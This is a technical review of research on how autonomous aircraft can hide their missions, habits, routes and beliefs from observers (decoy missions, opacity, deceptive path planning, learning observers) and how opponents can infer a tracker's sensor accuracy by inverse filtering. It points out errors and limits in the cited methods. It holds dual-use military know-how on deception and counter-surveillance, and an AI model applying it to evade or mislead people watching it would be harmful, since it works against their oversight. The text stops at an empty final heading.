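Whether a flight completes a timed mission depends on its history as well as its current map square. Hibbard and colleagues therefore add a clock to the state and, for each mission, a finite automaton, a small tracker that records how far the mission has progressed. The resulting "product MDP" can have a state for every combination of square, time and tracker readings. With 100 squares, 30 time steps and four readings per tracker, that is up to 768,000 states for four missions and about 197 million for eight. The planner can discard combinations that the aircraft cannot reach, but the number of states still grows exponentially with the number of missions.

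Finding the policy on the product MDP is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The main unknowns are the expected numbers of times the platform takes each action in each state. Flow constraints make the platform leave each state as often as it enters it, and each mission's completion probability is a sum of these expected counts. A yes-or-no variable for each mission indicates whether it is a candidate.

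The entropy is not a concave function, which rules out the most direct methods. But it is quasiconcave, meaning that the completion probabilities that reach any given entropy form a convex set. The planner can therefore use bisection. It picks a trial entropy and asks the solver whether any policy reaches it, then raises the lower limit if one does and reduces the upper limit if none does, until the limits almost meet. (The published algorithm has these two updates the wrong way round.)

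A method that needs less computation keeps the clock but drops the trackers. It uses the Fréchet inequalities, which bound the probability of a combination of events using only the probability of each event. If the platform is at the base with probability 0.98 at each of three required steps, it is there for all three with probability at least 3 × 0.98 − 2 = 0.94, however the events depend on each other. If it needs to be there at only one of several steps, the lower bound is the largest of the separate probabilities. The method covers four forms of mission, built from "always" and "eventually" within a time window.

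| Simulated case | Candidate missions | Time, exact / approximate | Real mission completed, exact / approximate | Entropy, exact / approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resupply | 2 | 9 s / 7 s | 0.950 / 0.971 | 1.000 / 0.999 bits |
| Resupply | 4 | 54 s / 25 s | 0.950 / 0.971 | 1.999 / 1.999 bits |
| Surveillance | 4 | 148 s / 27 s | 0.950 / 0.991 | 1.999 / 1.999 bits |

The approximate method loses almost no entropy in these cases. Because its bounds are conservative, the platform completes the real mission more often than the required 95 per cent of the time. In the surveillance case, where the platform must keep revisiting four outposts around a base, the method reduces the number of continuous unknowns from 22,209 to 617 but increases the number of yes-or-no variables from 3 to 239.

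In the larger resupply case, the real mission is to be at the blue base at steps 9 and 10, and the decoys are visits to three other bases at set times up to step 30. Hiding the delivery therefore triples the length of the plan, from 10 steps to 30. The logic represents only the platform's position, so an observer on the ground who sees which base receives the crates would still identify the real delivery.

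### Habits, position and past visits

Other planners protect different secrets, which changes what they minimise. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* protects the platform's habits, meaning the probabilities with which it moves from one state to the next. The observer sees the moves out of certain states and estimates those probabilities from the observed frequencies. The "transition information" of a state is

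1 / Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. It comes from Fisher information, and its reciprocal is the smallest total variance that an unbiased estimate from one observed move can have. An even two-way split has a transition information of 2, and a 90:10 split has 5.6. For a certain choice the value is infinite, because one observation is enough to learn the probabilities exactly.

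The planner minimises the expected total information leaked over a flight, counting each visit to a watched state, while still reaching its target with the required probability. The most random policy is not always the best. In a four-state example, one of the two actions at the first watched state leads towards a second watched state, and the optimal policy takes that action with probability 0.38. This makes the first choice slightly easier to estimate than an even split would, but the observer sees fewer visits to the second watched state.

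*Detection-averse optimal and receding-horizon control for Markov decision processes* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) describes a planner that protects the platform's present state, such as its position. The planner subtracts from the mission reward a penalty proportional to the observer's belief in the true state. For avoiding detection, the ideal outcome is an observer who is certain of a wrong position. A planner that maximised the entropy of the observer's belief would avoid that outcome, so entropy would be the wrong measure here.

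The observer in this model receives noisy measurements, knows the platform's ordinary objective and assumes that the platform pursues it optimally. Like Wang and colleagues' platform, this one runs a copy of the observer's filter. The platform's evasive actions could produce a measurement that the observer considers impossible, which would reveal that the platform was hiding. Li and colleagues therefore prohibit any action that risks such a measurement. They still allow very unlikely measurements, though a run of them would also look suspicious. Because beliefs vary continuously, the exact solution becomes impractical for large problems, so they also offer an approximate planner that looks only a few steps ahead.

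*Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) assumes the most demanding observer. This observer knows the platform's policy, the MDP and the error rates of its own sensors, and is missing only the platform's actions and exact states. The planner maximises the conditional entropy of a secret, given everything the observer sees during the flight, subject to a minimum mission reward. The secret can be where the platform started, whether it ended in one of a set of secret states, or how far it has got with a mission written in temporal logic.

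This measure is a stricter version of opacity. Traditionally, a system is opaque if every secret path has an innocent one that looks the same to the observer. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two paths produce identical observations, but the secret one has probability 0.99 and the innocent one 0.01. The system is opaque in the traditional sense, yet the observer is almost sure that the secret path was taken.

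Leakage is the amount by which a flight reduces an observer's uncertainty, so it can be high even when much uncertainty remains. The policy also affects how uncertain the observer was before the flight. If an aircraft's policy is never to leave its base, it leaks nothing about whether it has visited a site, but an observer who knows the policy already knows that it has not.

### Why memory helps

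Most MDP planners produce memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. For an ordinary cumulative reward, these policies usually perform as well as ones that use history, provided the state includes the time if there is a deadline. Shi and colleagues use a small example to show that memoryless policies can perform worse when the aim is to stay opaque.

The platform starts in a state with no sensor and has two steps. At each step it can wait or move. If it moves, it lands at site 1 or site 2 with equal probability and stays there. Each site has a sensor that detects the platform with probability 1/2 at each step. The secret is whether the platform ends at site 1.

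A policy with memory can wait on the first step and move on the second. The sensor then has only one chance to detect the platform. Half the time it does, and the observer knows which site the platform is at. The other half of the time the observer cannot tell which site it is at and has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

A memoryless policy must use the same action probabilities at the first and second steps, because the platform is in the same state at both. If the platform always moves at once, the sensor gets two chances, and the average uncertainty is only 0.25 bits. If it always waits, the observer knows the platform is at neither site. The best compromise is to wait with probability of about 0.55, which gives about 0.41 bits, but some flights then move too early and others never move.

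The planner can compute a policy with memory by adding the memory to the state, much as Hibbard and colleagues add their trackers, and then looking for a memoryless policy in the larger MDP. In this example, adding a clock to the state would be enough.

### Following the gradient of uncertainty

A policy gradient method starts with any policy and repeatedly adjusts its parameters in the direction that improves the objective. This direction is fairly easy to estimate for an ordinary reward, because the total is a sum of rewards at separate steps. The observer's uncertainty depends on the whole sequence of observations, so it can't be broken into such a sum.

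Shi and colleagues handle this with one matrix for each possible sensor reading. Each entry in a matrix is the probability that the platform gives that reading in one state and then moves to another. Multiplying the matrices in the order of the readings gives the probability of the whole sequence:

P(o₀, …, o_t) = 1ᵀ A(o_t) ⋯ A(o₀) μ₀,

where μ₀ is the distribution of starting states and 1ᵀ adds up the result over all final states. The policy's parameters appear only inside the matrices, so the product rule of calculus gives the gradient of this probability. A similar calculation gives the joint probability of the readings and the secret. From these two probabilities the planner obtains the observer's belief and the gradient of the conditional entropy.

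Six possible readings at each of 13 moments give about 13 billion possible sequences, too many to evaluate one by one, so the planner simulates a sample of flights and averages over those. To keep the mission reward at the required level, it adds the margin above that level to the objective, with a weight that rises whenever the reward falls short. Shi and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to a local optimum under standard assumptions, although a better policy may exist.

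They tested the method on a grid with five sensors, each of which misses the platform 30 per cent of the time. The observer's remaining uncertainty about whether the platform ended in a secret cell reached 0.888 bits out of a possible 1, with a reward just above the minimum. For a yes-or-no secret, 0.888 bits means that even the best guess is wrong at least 30 per cent of the time. (Shi and colleagues motivate their measure with a version of Fano's inequality, which relates remaining uncertainty to wrong guesses, but that version divides by zero for yes-or-no secrets.)

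The starting point was harder to hide because the platform could not reach its goal without passing some of the sensors. With three equally likely starting cells, uncertainty about the starting point fell from 1.58 bits to 1.01.

In a smaller example, the secret was the platform's progress through its mission, and the observer's best guess was wrong 38.4 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues also tried a standard method that rewards random actions, at 11 different strengths, but the observer's error rate never rose much above 20 per cent, even when the policy was almost entirely random. The better policy used the places where the sensors were unreliable or could not distinguish one state from another, which the standard method does not take into account.

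### Ambiguous routes and false destinations

Deceptive path planning applies the same idea to the route. The platform can conceal its real goal by flying a route that fits several goals about equally well, or it can suggest a false one by flying towards a decoy first. Fang, Sadler and Blum (2026), in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner*, call these strategies ambiguity and exaggeration.

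Suppose the real site and a decoy are each 5 kilometres from the platform's starting point and 6 kilometres apart. The midline between the sites reaches their halfway point 4 kilometres from the start. The table gives the length of several routes and the belief of an observer who uses Dragan and Srinivasa's detour formula, with equal initial beliefs and one unit of cost per kilometre.

| Route to the real site | Length | Extra distance | Belief in the real site |
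|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 km | none | 0.92 at the halfway point |
| 2 km along the midline, then direct | 5.6 km | 12% | 0.50 at the turn |
| 4 km along the midline, then direct | 7.0 km | 40% | 0.50 at the turn |
| Halfway to the decoy, then direct | 7.4 km | 48% | 0.08 at the turn |
| All the way to the decoy, then direct | 11.0 km | 120% | 0.002 at the turn |

Keeping the goal ambiguous requires little extra flying if the platform needs to hide it for only the first part of the flight. Exaggeration, in which the platform heads towards a decoy, requires more. But by halfway to the decoy, this observer's uncertainty has fallen to about 0.4 bits, with almost all of its belief on the wrong site. A planner that maximised entropy would therefore choose the midline, while a detection-averse planner would choose the decoy.

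Fang and colleagues' planner plans only a few steps ahead. It gives each possible short path a probability proportional to exp(−λ × cost), picks one at random using those probabilities, and then plans again. The choice becomes less random as λ rises, until the platform nearly always takes the lowest-cost path. For exaggeration, progress towards either the real goal or the decoy lowers the cost, with weights that change during the flight. For ambiguity, the cost rises with the difference between the platform's distances to the two goals.

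Earlier methods usually planned the whole route at once and had to start again if anything changed. In one simple case, Fang and colleagues compared their planner with a linear program that optimises the whole route. Their planner's paths followed the optimised route closely at λ = 12 and spread out around it at λ = 4. The planner could also react to a decoy that moved during the flight, which might be useful if the decoy is a vehicle.

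### Observers who learn from earlier missions

An observer who watches the same base for months can compare each route with the aircraft's destination. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive missions against such an observer, a neural network first trained on ordinary shortest paths. On each mission, the network received the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and assigned a probability to each of five possible goals. It then received the full route and the true goal for one more training step, and the platform received the network's prediction.

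Cao and colleagues compared their method, DeMP, with four others. One flew the platform to its goal without deception, and two were existing deceptive planners, AM and DEAM, which do not adapt. The fourth adjusted its policy after every mission in response to the observer's latest prediction, but the observer had also changed by the next mission, so each adjustment was based on an outdated version of the observer. DeMP makes the same adjustments, but after every second mission it also changes the policy from which the next round of adjustments starts.

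Over 100 runs on maps of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares, DeMP kept the observer's belief in the true goal lower than the four other methods did. Those four became steadily easier to predict, and by the last mission the observer recognised their goals early in the flight. AM did well at first because the observer had never seen deceptive routes, but its routes hardly changed and the observer soon learned them. DeMP's routes were slightly longer than the others'.

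In a second test, pursuers headed for whichever goal the observer considered most likely. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with the platforms and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 missions. The capture rate rose with experience for every method, but most slowly for DeMP, so DeMP slows the observer's progress but does not stop it.

Two features of the experiment favour the platform. First, the observer reported its predictions after each mission, so the platform could measure how well it was hiding. A real opponent would not report them, and the platform could only guess. Second, the observer trained only on the latest mission. A real opponent could retrain on every route it had recorded, which might work much better against a platform that keeps changing its behaviour.

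DeMP showed a measurable advantage in simulation, but the theorem that Cao and colleagues prove does not explain it. The theorem shows that DeMP's full update contains a term that accounts for the observer's next training step. Computing that term requires the observer's internal parameters, which the platform does not have, and the experiments used a simplified update without second-order terms.

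### Teams

Several platforms can share the work of deception. In one of Fang and colleagues' simulations, two platforms had a joint energy budget of 1,500 units and could use up to 450 of those units on detours. When both used energy at the same rate, they made similar detours. When one used energy four times as fast as the other, the more efficient one made most of the detours.

Coordination makes planning much harder. A platform that can move in four directions and plans three steps ahead has 64 possible paths. Four platforms that plan separately evaluate 256 paths in total. If the planning objective depends on what they do together, the planner may have to consider every combination of paths, or about 16.8 million. Fang and colleagues suggest searching only the most promising combinations, or coordinating only some of the platforms. Their joint planner also assumes that every platform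 knows the positions and goals of all the others. If the team exchanges this information by radio, an interceptor can study those transmissions too.

In their most elaborate example, taken from volleyball, three attackers threaten one side of the court while a fourth keeps a path open to the real point of attack on the other side. The planner produced this split without assigning roles in advance, so any of the attackers could end up in that fourth role.

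None of these simulations includes an observer who makes predictions, so they show that the planner can produce the intended paths but not whether those paths would deceive anyone. Fang and colleagues modelled their costs on a linear program, and they do report that studies with people supported that program's deceptiveness.

### If the observer knows the method

In the delivery example, an observer who knows that the planner had to complete the real mission with a probability of at least 0.9 can rule out A, because the policy completes that delivery only 60 per cent of the time. The 0.97 bits of uncertainty then disappear. The same weakness could exist in Hibbard and colleagues' simulations despite their near-perfect scores. If a policy completed the real mission 95 per cent of the time and each of three decoys only 87 per cent of the time, the averaging rule would still give 1.999 bits.

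The remedy is to set the candidacy threshold β equal to the required success probability Γ. If the platform can complete every mission on the list with that probability, and the missions are about equally likely to succeed, the best policy is the same whichever mission is real. As long as the planner breaks ties the same way each time, an observer who knows the method learns nothing from the policy about which mission is real. The drawback is that the platform flies all the missions nearly every time.

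Exaggeration fares worst, because if the observer knows that the platform always starts towards the decoy, and there are only two sites, the first part of the flight reveals the real one. The volleyball tactic has a similar flaw, since a defender who knows about the three-to-one split can look for the attacker who is alone. A platform could fly directly to its goal on some missions and exaggerate on others, but the direct flights would then reveal the goal to an observer who takes the platform's heading at face value.

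Li and colleagues' method is designed for an observer who does not suspect that the platform is hiding. An observer who does suspect it can replace the assumed policy in its filter with an evasive one, which makes the platform's model of the observer wrong. The work on least inferable policies has a similar limitation. It assumes that the observer has no information beyond the moves it sees, but an observer who knew the method, the MDP and the target could compute the platform's probabilities without watching any flights.

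Shi and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the policy is disclosed, because it assumes an observer who already knows the policy. It also covers observers who know less, since they can't do better on average with the same sensor readings.

A route along the midline can also pass this test, provided flights to either site use the same stretch in the same way. Observations on that stretch then leave the observer's belief unchanged, no matter how well the observer knows the method or how many flights it has watched, but the protection ends when the aircraft turns toward one of the sites.

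### More flights, and a different list

Repeated flights let an observer measure what the planners are designed to obscure. An observer needs roughly a hundred flights to distinguish a completion rate of 95 per cent from one of 87 per cent. For the least inferable policies, an even split is the hardest to estimate, but after 200 observed choices the typical error in its probability is only about 3.5 percentage points. Such a policy slows the observer down, but the theory applies only if the policy stays the same from flight to flight, which also lets the observer accumulate evidence.

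In Shi and colleagues' setting, earlier flights help an observer who already knows the policy only if the secret stays the same, as when the platform always starts from the same hidden base. Each flight under their grid policy leaks about 0.57 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the starting point, so in principle three flights could be enough to reveal it.

The observer may also consider different goals from those the platform plans around. Cao and colleagues' observer chooses among the same five goals as the platform, and Hibbard and colleagues' averaging rule treats every candidate as equally plausible beforehand. An opponent who already thinks the real site is nine times as likely as the decoy will still think so at the end of the midline, because an ambiguous route adds no evidence either way. If the decoy is not on the opponent's list, the detour towards it wastes fuel.

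Even the observer modelled by Shi and colleagues can differ from the real one, because the planner has to assume how good the observer's sensors are. In the two-site example, waiting and then moving leaves the observer with 0.5 bits of uncertainty if the sensors detect the platform half the time. If the real sensors detect it 90 per cent of the time, the same policy leaves only 0.1 bits.

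## Inferring sensor accuracy from the aircraft's reactions

An opponent can estimate how accurate an aircraft's sensors are by giving it something to track and watching how it reacts. Suppose the aircraft is following the opponent's truck. The truck's crew know exactly where they are, and they can see the aircraft circle, close in or turn its camera. They can work back from those reactions to the beliefs and measurements that led to them, and so estimate how often the sensors are wrong.

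This is a form of inverse filtering, and most papers on it are written from the target's point of view. They call the target "us" or the "defender", and the tracking system the "adversary" or the "attacker". In this report's terms, the tracking system is the platform, and the observer is whoever controls the target.

### A small example

Suppose a sensor can report only a detection or nothing, and a truck is either parked in a clearing or somewhere else. If the sensor's detection rate is d and its false-alarm rate is f, each detection multiplies the platform's odds that the truck is in the clearing by r = d/f, and each report of nothing multiplies them by s = (1 − d)/(1 − f).

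Suppose the crew work out that one look raised the platform's belief from 0.5 to 0.889, and that another look lowered it from 0.5 to 0.182. The odds went from 1 to 8 in the first case and from 1 to 0.222 in the second. Solving the two equations gives

f = (1 − s)/(r − s) = 0.1 and d = r × f = 0.8.

These are the error rates that the platform's software assumes, and the true rates may be different. But the crew can now tell which changes in the platform's belief came from a detection, so they can estimate the true rates by counting detections. If the truck was in the clearing for 100 looks and the platform registered 70 detections, the true detection rate is about 0.7.

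### From actions to error rates

*Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems*, by Mattila, Rojas, Krishnamurthy and Wahlberg, extends this to a moving target with any finite number of states and a sensor with any finite number of readings. The observer knows both numbers, the target's movements and the platform's cost function, but sees only the platform's actions. It recovers the sensor's error rates in four steps.

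The observer begins by turning each action into a belief. A rational platform chooses the action u with the lowest expected cost, and at the minimum the slope of the expected cost is zero. If π(i) is the platform's belief in state i and c(i, u) is the cost of action u in that state, then

Σ π(i) ∇c(i, u) = 0 and Σ π(i) = 1.

The observer knows the cost function and has seen u, so these are linear equations in the beliefs. Suppose the truck may be at a crossroads, at a bridge 10 km to the east or at a farm 10 km to the north, and the platform points its camera to minimise the expected squared distance from the truck. The best aim is the average of the three positions, weighted by belief. A camera aimed 2 km east and 5 km north of the crossroads implies beliefs of 0.2 in the bridge, 0.5 in the farm and 0.3 in the crossroads. The method would fail if the three places lay in a straight line,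 because an aim at the middle one could mean certainty that the truck is there or a split between the two ends.

In the second step, the observer uses successive beliefs to find the filter's settings. When the sensor gives reading y, the filter computes

new belief = M(y) × old belief, rescaled to add up to one.

The matrix M(y) combines the software's models of how the target moves between states and how likely reading y is in each state. Multiplying each update by its rescaling denominator gives equations that are linear in the entries of M(y). With X states, M(y) has X² entries, and each update supplies X − 1 independent equations. These equations determine M(y) only up to an overall scale, which leaves X² − 1 unknowns, so the observer needs at least X + 1 updates for each reading y.

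The observer does not know which reading caused which update, so it also has to sort the updates into groups. Trying every grouping would take far too long, so Mattila and colleagues solve an easier optimisation problem that finds a candidate matrix for each update and favours solutions in which many candidates are identical. They then group similar candidates and solve each group's equations exactly. The observer can work out the missing scales and separate the movement table from the sensor table because the probabilities in each row of both tables must add up to one.

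The third step is quick. The observer knows the filter's settings, so for each pair of successive beliefs it checks which reading leads from one to the other. In the fourth step it compares those readings with the target's true states:

estimated probability of reading j in state i = (steps in state i with reading j) / (steps in state i).

### When the answer is unique

Mattila and colleagues prove that two different filters cannot produce the same beliefs if three conditions hold. First, the software must treat every move between states, and every reading in every state, as possible. Second, no state's movement probabilities may be a mixture of those of other states. Third, no reading's pattern of likelihoods may be a mixture of those of other readings. The third condition means that the sensor cannot have more distinct readings than there are states, though Mattila and colleagues say that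 this condition can be relaxed.

The remaining condition is that, for each reading, the observer needs X + 1 instances in which the platform held sufficiently different beliefs just before the reading. With three states, the possible beliefs form a triangle, and no three of the four beliefs may lie on one line. A platform that is nearly always certain of the target's state gives the observer poor data because its beliefs cluster in the corners of the triangle.

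Mattila and colleagues tested the second step on two simulated systems. In the first, the target moved at random around a ring of five places, and the sensor had three readings, none with a probability above 0.4 in any place. This system breaks the first condition, since the target can reach only two places at each step. The second had three states and a better sensor, whose most likely reading had a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the state. They ran 100 simulations for each number of beliefs and counted a run as successful when the errors in both recovered tables were below 0.001.

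The method often succeeded with about 50 beliefs in both systems. Rough bounds calculated beforehand had suggested 375 for the ring and 540 for the other system. Counting equations gives minimums of 18 and 12 updates, respectively. With 50 beliefs, the computation took about 30 seconds on a 1.9 GHz processor. A version that already knew the readings did only slightly better, so having to sort the updates adds little difficulty.

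These simulations started from exact beliefs, so they did not test how well an observer could recover beliefs from a real aircraft's manoeuvres. They also did not include the final count of readings.

### How the observer can overtake the platform

The observer's estimate of the error rates can become more accurate than the platform's own. The platform normally relies on a calibration made before the flight, and in the air it has no independent record of where the target is. The observer has that record, so each reaction improves its estimate. Suppose the manufacturer measured a detection rate of 80 per cent from 200 test looks, which gives a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. An observer who recovers the readings correctly will match this after 200 looks at the target in the same state, and will halve the error to 1.4 points after 800.

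An observer can infer the sensor's accuracy even if the platform's filter is poorly set, as long as the settings meet the uniqueness conditions. The second step recovers whatever the software assumes, and the fourth estimates the true accuracy from the readings alone, so the observer can compare the two. If the software assumes a detection rate of 0.8 but the true rate in rain is 0.6, the observer learns that the platform will conclude too readily that a place is empty. The platform could remove this advantage by recalibrating in flight, but it would need targets at known positions.

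### Noisy and coarse reactions

The first step of Mattila and colleagues' method requires the exact action, although they describe the method as covering beliefs observed in noise. In the camera example, misjudging the aim by 100 metres changes an inferred belief by 0.01. This error has little effect near 0.5, but misreading a belief of 0.98 as 0.99 roughly doubles the inferred odds, from 49 to 99. The equations for different updates would then be inconsistent, so the second step would have no exact solution.

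Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy avoid this by treating the platform's belief as another unknown to estimate. The observer keeps a probability distribution over the beliefs the platform might hold. At each step, it works out which beliefs could follow, given the target's true state, and raises the probability of those that best explain the action it saw. If the numbers of states and possible readings are finite, the calculation is exact but soon becomes unmanageable. A sensor with three possible readings can produce 729 sequences in six steps and about 3.5 billion in 20, and each sequence may lead to a different belief.

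Even coarse reactions are informative. In the simulations of *What Did Your Adversary Believe?*, the platform took one action if its belief in the first of three states was at least 0.5, and another otherwise. Over 1,000 six-step runs, an observer who used the actions from the whole run estimated the platform's earlier beliefs more accurately, on average, than one who used only the actions seen up to each moment. In one example, later actions ruled out a belief that the earlier actions had left possible.

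Coarse reactions limit the leakage, since a platform that shows only two distinct reactions can reveal at most 1 bit per step. But this observer already knew the sensor's error rates, which the paper calls a stronger assumption than knowing the platform's policy.

### The inverse Kalman filter

If the target's position varies continuously, the platform may track it with a Kalman filter. Consider a target on a line that the platform expects to stay roughly where it is, and a sensor that measures its position directly. The platform moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards each new measurement:

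new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × measurement.

The measurement is the true position plus sensor noise, so

new estimate = (1 − K) × old estimate + K × true position + K × noise.

The observer knows the true position. If it also knows the model, it can calculate K in advance, because a Kalman filter's gain depends on the noise levels and not on the measurements. Only the platform's estimate and the noise are unknown, so the observer can run a second Kalman filter that treats the platform's estimate as the moving object and the platform's actions as noisy measurements of it. If K is 0.5, the old estimate was 100 metres and the target is now at 110 metres, the observer predicts a new estimate of 105 metres before it has seen any reaction.

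Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy show that, for a stationary target, the observer is less uncertain about the platform's estimate than the platform is about the target. Without seeing any reactions, the observer would be exactly as uncertain as the platform, because its only unknown is the sensor noise that also misleads the platform. Each reaction it sees adds information. If its observations of the reactions are as noisy as the platform's sensor, its variance after the first reaction is half the platform's.

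This filter assumes the observer knows the sensor. To estimate the sensor's quality as well, the observer can run the filter for many candidate values and choose the one that makes the observed actions most likely. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy did this for the sensor's sensitivity, the number by which it multiplies the target's state before noise is added. They simulated 1,000 steps, with the same noise level in the sensor and in the observer's view of the actions.

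They then calculated the Cramér–Rao bound, which is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. The table gives its square root, the smallest typical error such an estimate can have.

| True sensitivity | Error using the sensor's own measurements | Error using only the platform's actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
| 1.5 | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.58 |

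The accuracy of a good sensor is harder to infer from outside. With a sensitivity of 3, the platform's estimate moves about 95 per cent of the way to the target's true position at every step, so a better sensor would produce almost the same reactions. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it moves only about 36 per cent of the way, so a small improvement would be easier to detect.

The observer may also be able to choose target movements that reveal more. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy give conditions under which one pattern of movement produces stronger reactions, relative to the observer's noise, than another. One condition is that the platform's response increases with the state, as it might if the states were levels of threat. They outline a trial-and-error algorithm to find the pattern that gives the best estimate of the sensor, but they did not test it numerically.

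### Curved models and particles

Many real sensors are not linear. A camera, for example, measures an angle, which changes quickly when the target is close and slowly when it is far away. An extended Kalman filter handles such a sensor by approximating each curve with a straight line at the current estimate. The first part of *Inverse Extended Kalman Filter* (2022) constructs the matching inverse filter. Unlike in the linear case, the observer cannot calculate the gain in advance, because it depends on the platform's estimates. The second part deals with more strongly nonlinear models, and with observers who know neither the platform's filter nor the model behind it.

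*Inverse Unscented Kalman Filter* (2023) uses an unscented filter, which avoids the straight-line approximation by passing a few carefully chosen points through the curved equations and calculating the new mean and spread from the results. Like the extended version, this filter describes uncertainty with a bell-shaped distribution.

A particle filter can represent a distribution of any shape. Krishnamurthy and Rangaswamy (2019) outlined an inverse version, and *Inverse Particle Filter* (Singh, Chattopadhyay and Mishra, 2024) developed and tested one. Each particle is a guess at the platform's current estimate. For each particle, the observer draws a reading the sensor might have produced given the target's true state, then runs a copy of the platform's filter on that reading. The observer then gives more weight to the particles that best explain the observed action and resamples as usual.

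Singh and colleagues prove that this method approaches the best possible inverse filter as the number of particles grows. Quadrupling the number of particles halves their bound on the typical error. But the bound may grow during a long flight, and they assume the observer knows the model and the platform's filter.

They compared the inverse filters in three simulated systems. The observer usually modelled the platform's filter as an extended Kalman filter, whether or not the platform used one. In the system with non-Gaussian disturbances, the inverse particle filter used an unscented Kalman filter as the model instead.

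| Simulated system | Runs | Most accurate if the platform used an extended Kalman filter | Most accurate if it used another filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strongly curved variable | 250 | Inverse extended and inverse particle filters, about equal | Inverse particle filter (platform used a particle filter) |
| Tracking by bearing alone | 100 | Inverse extended filter | Inverse extended filter (platform used a particle filter) |
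| Non-Gaussian disturbances | 100 | Inverse extended filter | Inverse unscented filter (platform used an unscented filter); inverse unscented and particle filters, about equal (platform used an unscented particle filter) |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the inverse particle filter gives better estimates, especially when the observer assumes the wrong filter. The exception is the bearing-only system, which is the one most like an aircraft following a vehicle with a camera. In the first system, the inverse particle filter estimated its own error more accurately than the inverse extended filter, which overstated its errors. The inverse particle filter took 0.16 seconds for 20 steps with 500 particles, compared with 0.01 seconds for the inverse extended filter, but both are fast enough to use during a flight.

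The doctoral thesis *Inverse Stochastic Filtering for Inverse Cognition in Counter-Adversarial Systems* (Singh, 2025) brings these methods together and adds others. One group covers targets whose movements or jamming the platform's model does not include. Another uses random samples to handle systems with very many variables.

Singh also proves that, for several of the Kalman-type versions, the observer's errors stay bounded under mild conditions if the platform's own filter is stable. The observer can therefore follow a tracker that works properly.

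Most of these filters assume that the observer knows the equations for the target, the sensor and the reactions. When the observer doesn't know them, Singh proposes learning the unknown functions from data while estimating the state. In simulation, a version using the unscented method was more accurate than one using straight-line approximations. Singh and colleagues also describe a particle version built from neural networks, but their paper does not test it. The simplest way to train this version is on the platform's true estimates and readings, which an opponent would not have. It could also be trained on the observed actions alone, but they provide less information.

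### Acting on a false belief

Lourenço, Mattila and colleagues (2020), in *How to Protect Your Privacy?*, take the platform's side. Their observer knows the platform's cost function and works out the set of beliefs that would make the observed action the best one. The platform can mislead this observer by choosing a slightly worse action, subject to a budget:

expected cost of the chosen action ≤ (1 + budget) × lowest possible expected cost.

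In the camera example, the platform's beliefs are 0.3 in the crossroads, 0.2 in the bridge and 0.5 in the farm. Its best aim has an expected squared distance of 41 km². Moving the aim 2 km south raises this to 45 km², which is within a 10 per cent budget. The observer then infers beliefs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and concludes that the platform favours the crossroads over the farm.

Lourenço and colleagues offer five criteria for choosing the misleading action.

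| Criterion | What the action must achieve |
|---|---|
| Infeasibility | No belief is consistent with it |
| Non-uniqueness | At least one belief other than the true one is consistent with it |
| Non-existence | The true belief is not consistent with it |
| Desired obfuscation | The consistent beliefs are as close as possible to a false belief that the platform has chosen |
| Maximal obfuscation | The consistent beliefs are as far as possible from the true one |

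Infeasibility shows the observer that the platform is hiding something. Non-uniqueness leaves the true belief among the candidates, so an observer with more knowledge may still identify it. Non-existence removes the true belief from the candidates, but the criterion can be met even when the observer's estimate is only slightly wrong. The last two criteria measure distance. Desired obfuscation seems the most useful for a platform that wants the opponent to guard the wrong site.

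Finding the best action directly is usually too hard, because the privacy score does not have a single smooth peak. Lourenço and colleagues therefore let the platform choose at random from a fixed list of candidate actions. They calculate each candidate's privacy score and expected cost beforehand, and the unknowns are the probabilities p(u):

maximise Σ p(u) × privacy(u), subject to Σ p(u) × cost(u) ≤ cost limit and Σ p(u) = 1.

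This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Apart from the requirement that no probability be negative, it has only two constraints, so there is always a best solution that uses at most two actions. In the simulation, the solution at one time step used exactly two.

In the simulation, an investor divides money among three stocks in a market with three possible conditions, while a rival watches the portfolio. Without protection, the rival's set of inferred beliefs always contained the investor's true belief. With maximal obfuscation and a 10 per cent budget, both the direct method and the random one kept the true belief out of that set. The random method moved the inferred beliefs further from the truth on average, partly because the direct method sometimes settled on a local optimum. However, the random method cost more and met the budget only on average, whereas the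 direct method never exceeded it.

Lourenço and colleagues also varied the budget, with 20 simulations at each level. Privacy rose with the budget and then levelled off, because the investor was already choosing the action furthest from the best one. (Their formula for the limit assumes a positive cost. The investor's cost is risk minus expected return, which can be negative, and a percentage increase would then set the limit below the lowest possible cost.)

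A percentage budget protects a platform least when its belief is concentrated on one place. If the platform has a belief of 0.98 in the farm and 0.01 in each of the other places, the lowest expected squared distance is about 3 km², and 10 per cent of that allows the camera to move by about 540 metres. The observer would still infer a belief of at least 0.92 in the farm. A fixed allowance would hide more, but it would do so when the platform gains most from acting on its belief.

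The defence also treats each action separately. An observer who watches a sequence of actions can check whether the inferred beliefs are consistent with a single Bayesian filter, and a series of unrelated false beliefs probably would not be. Lourenço and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who knows how the platform updates its beliefs can infer more, but leave that case to future work. They did not test whether the method protects the sensor's error rates. False beliefs should disrupt Mattila and colleagues' second step, but an observer who allows for noise might still estimate the rates from a long enough record.

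### How realistic the assumptions are

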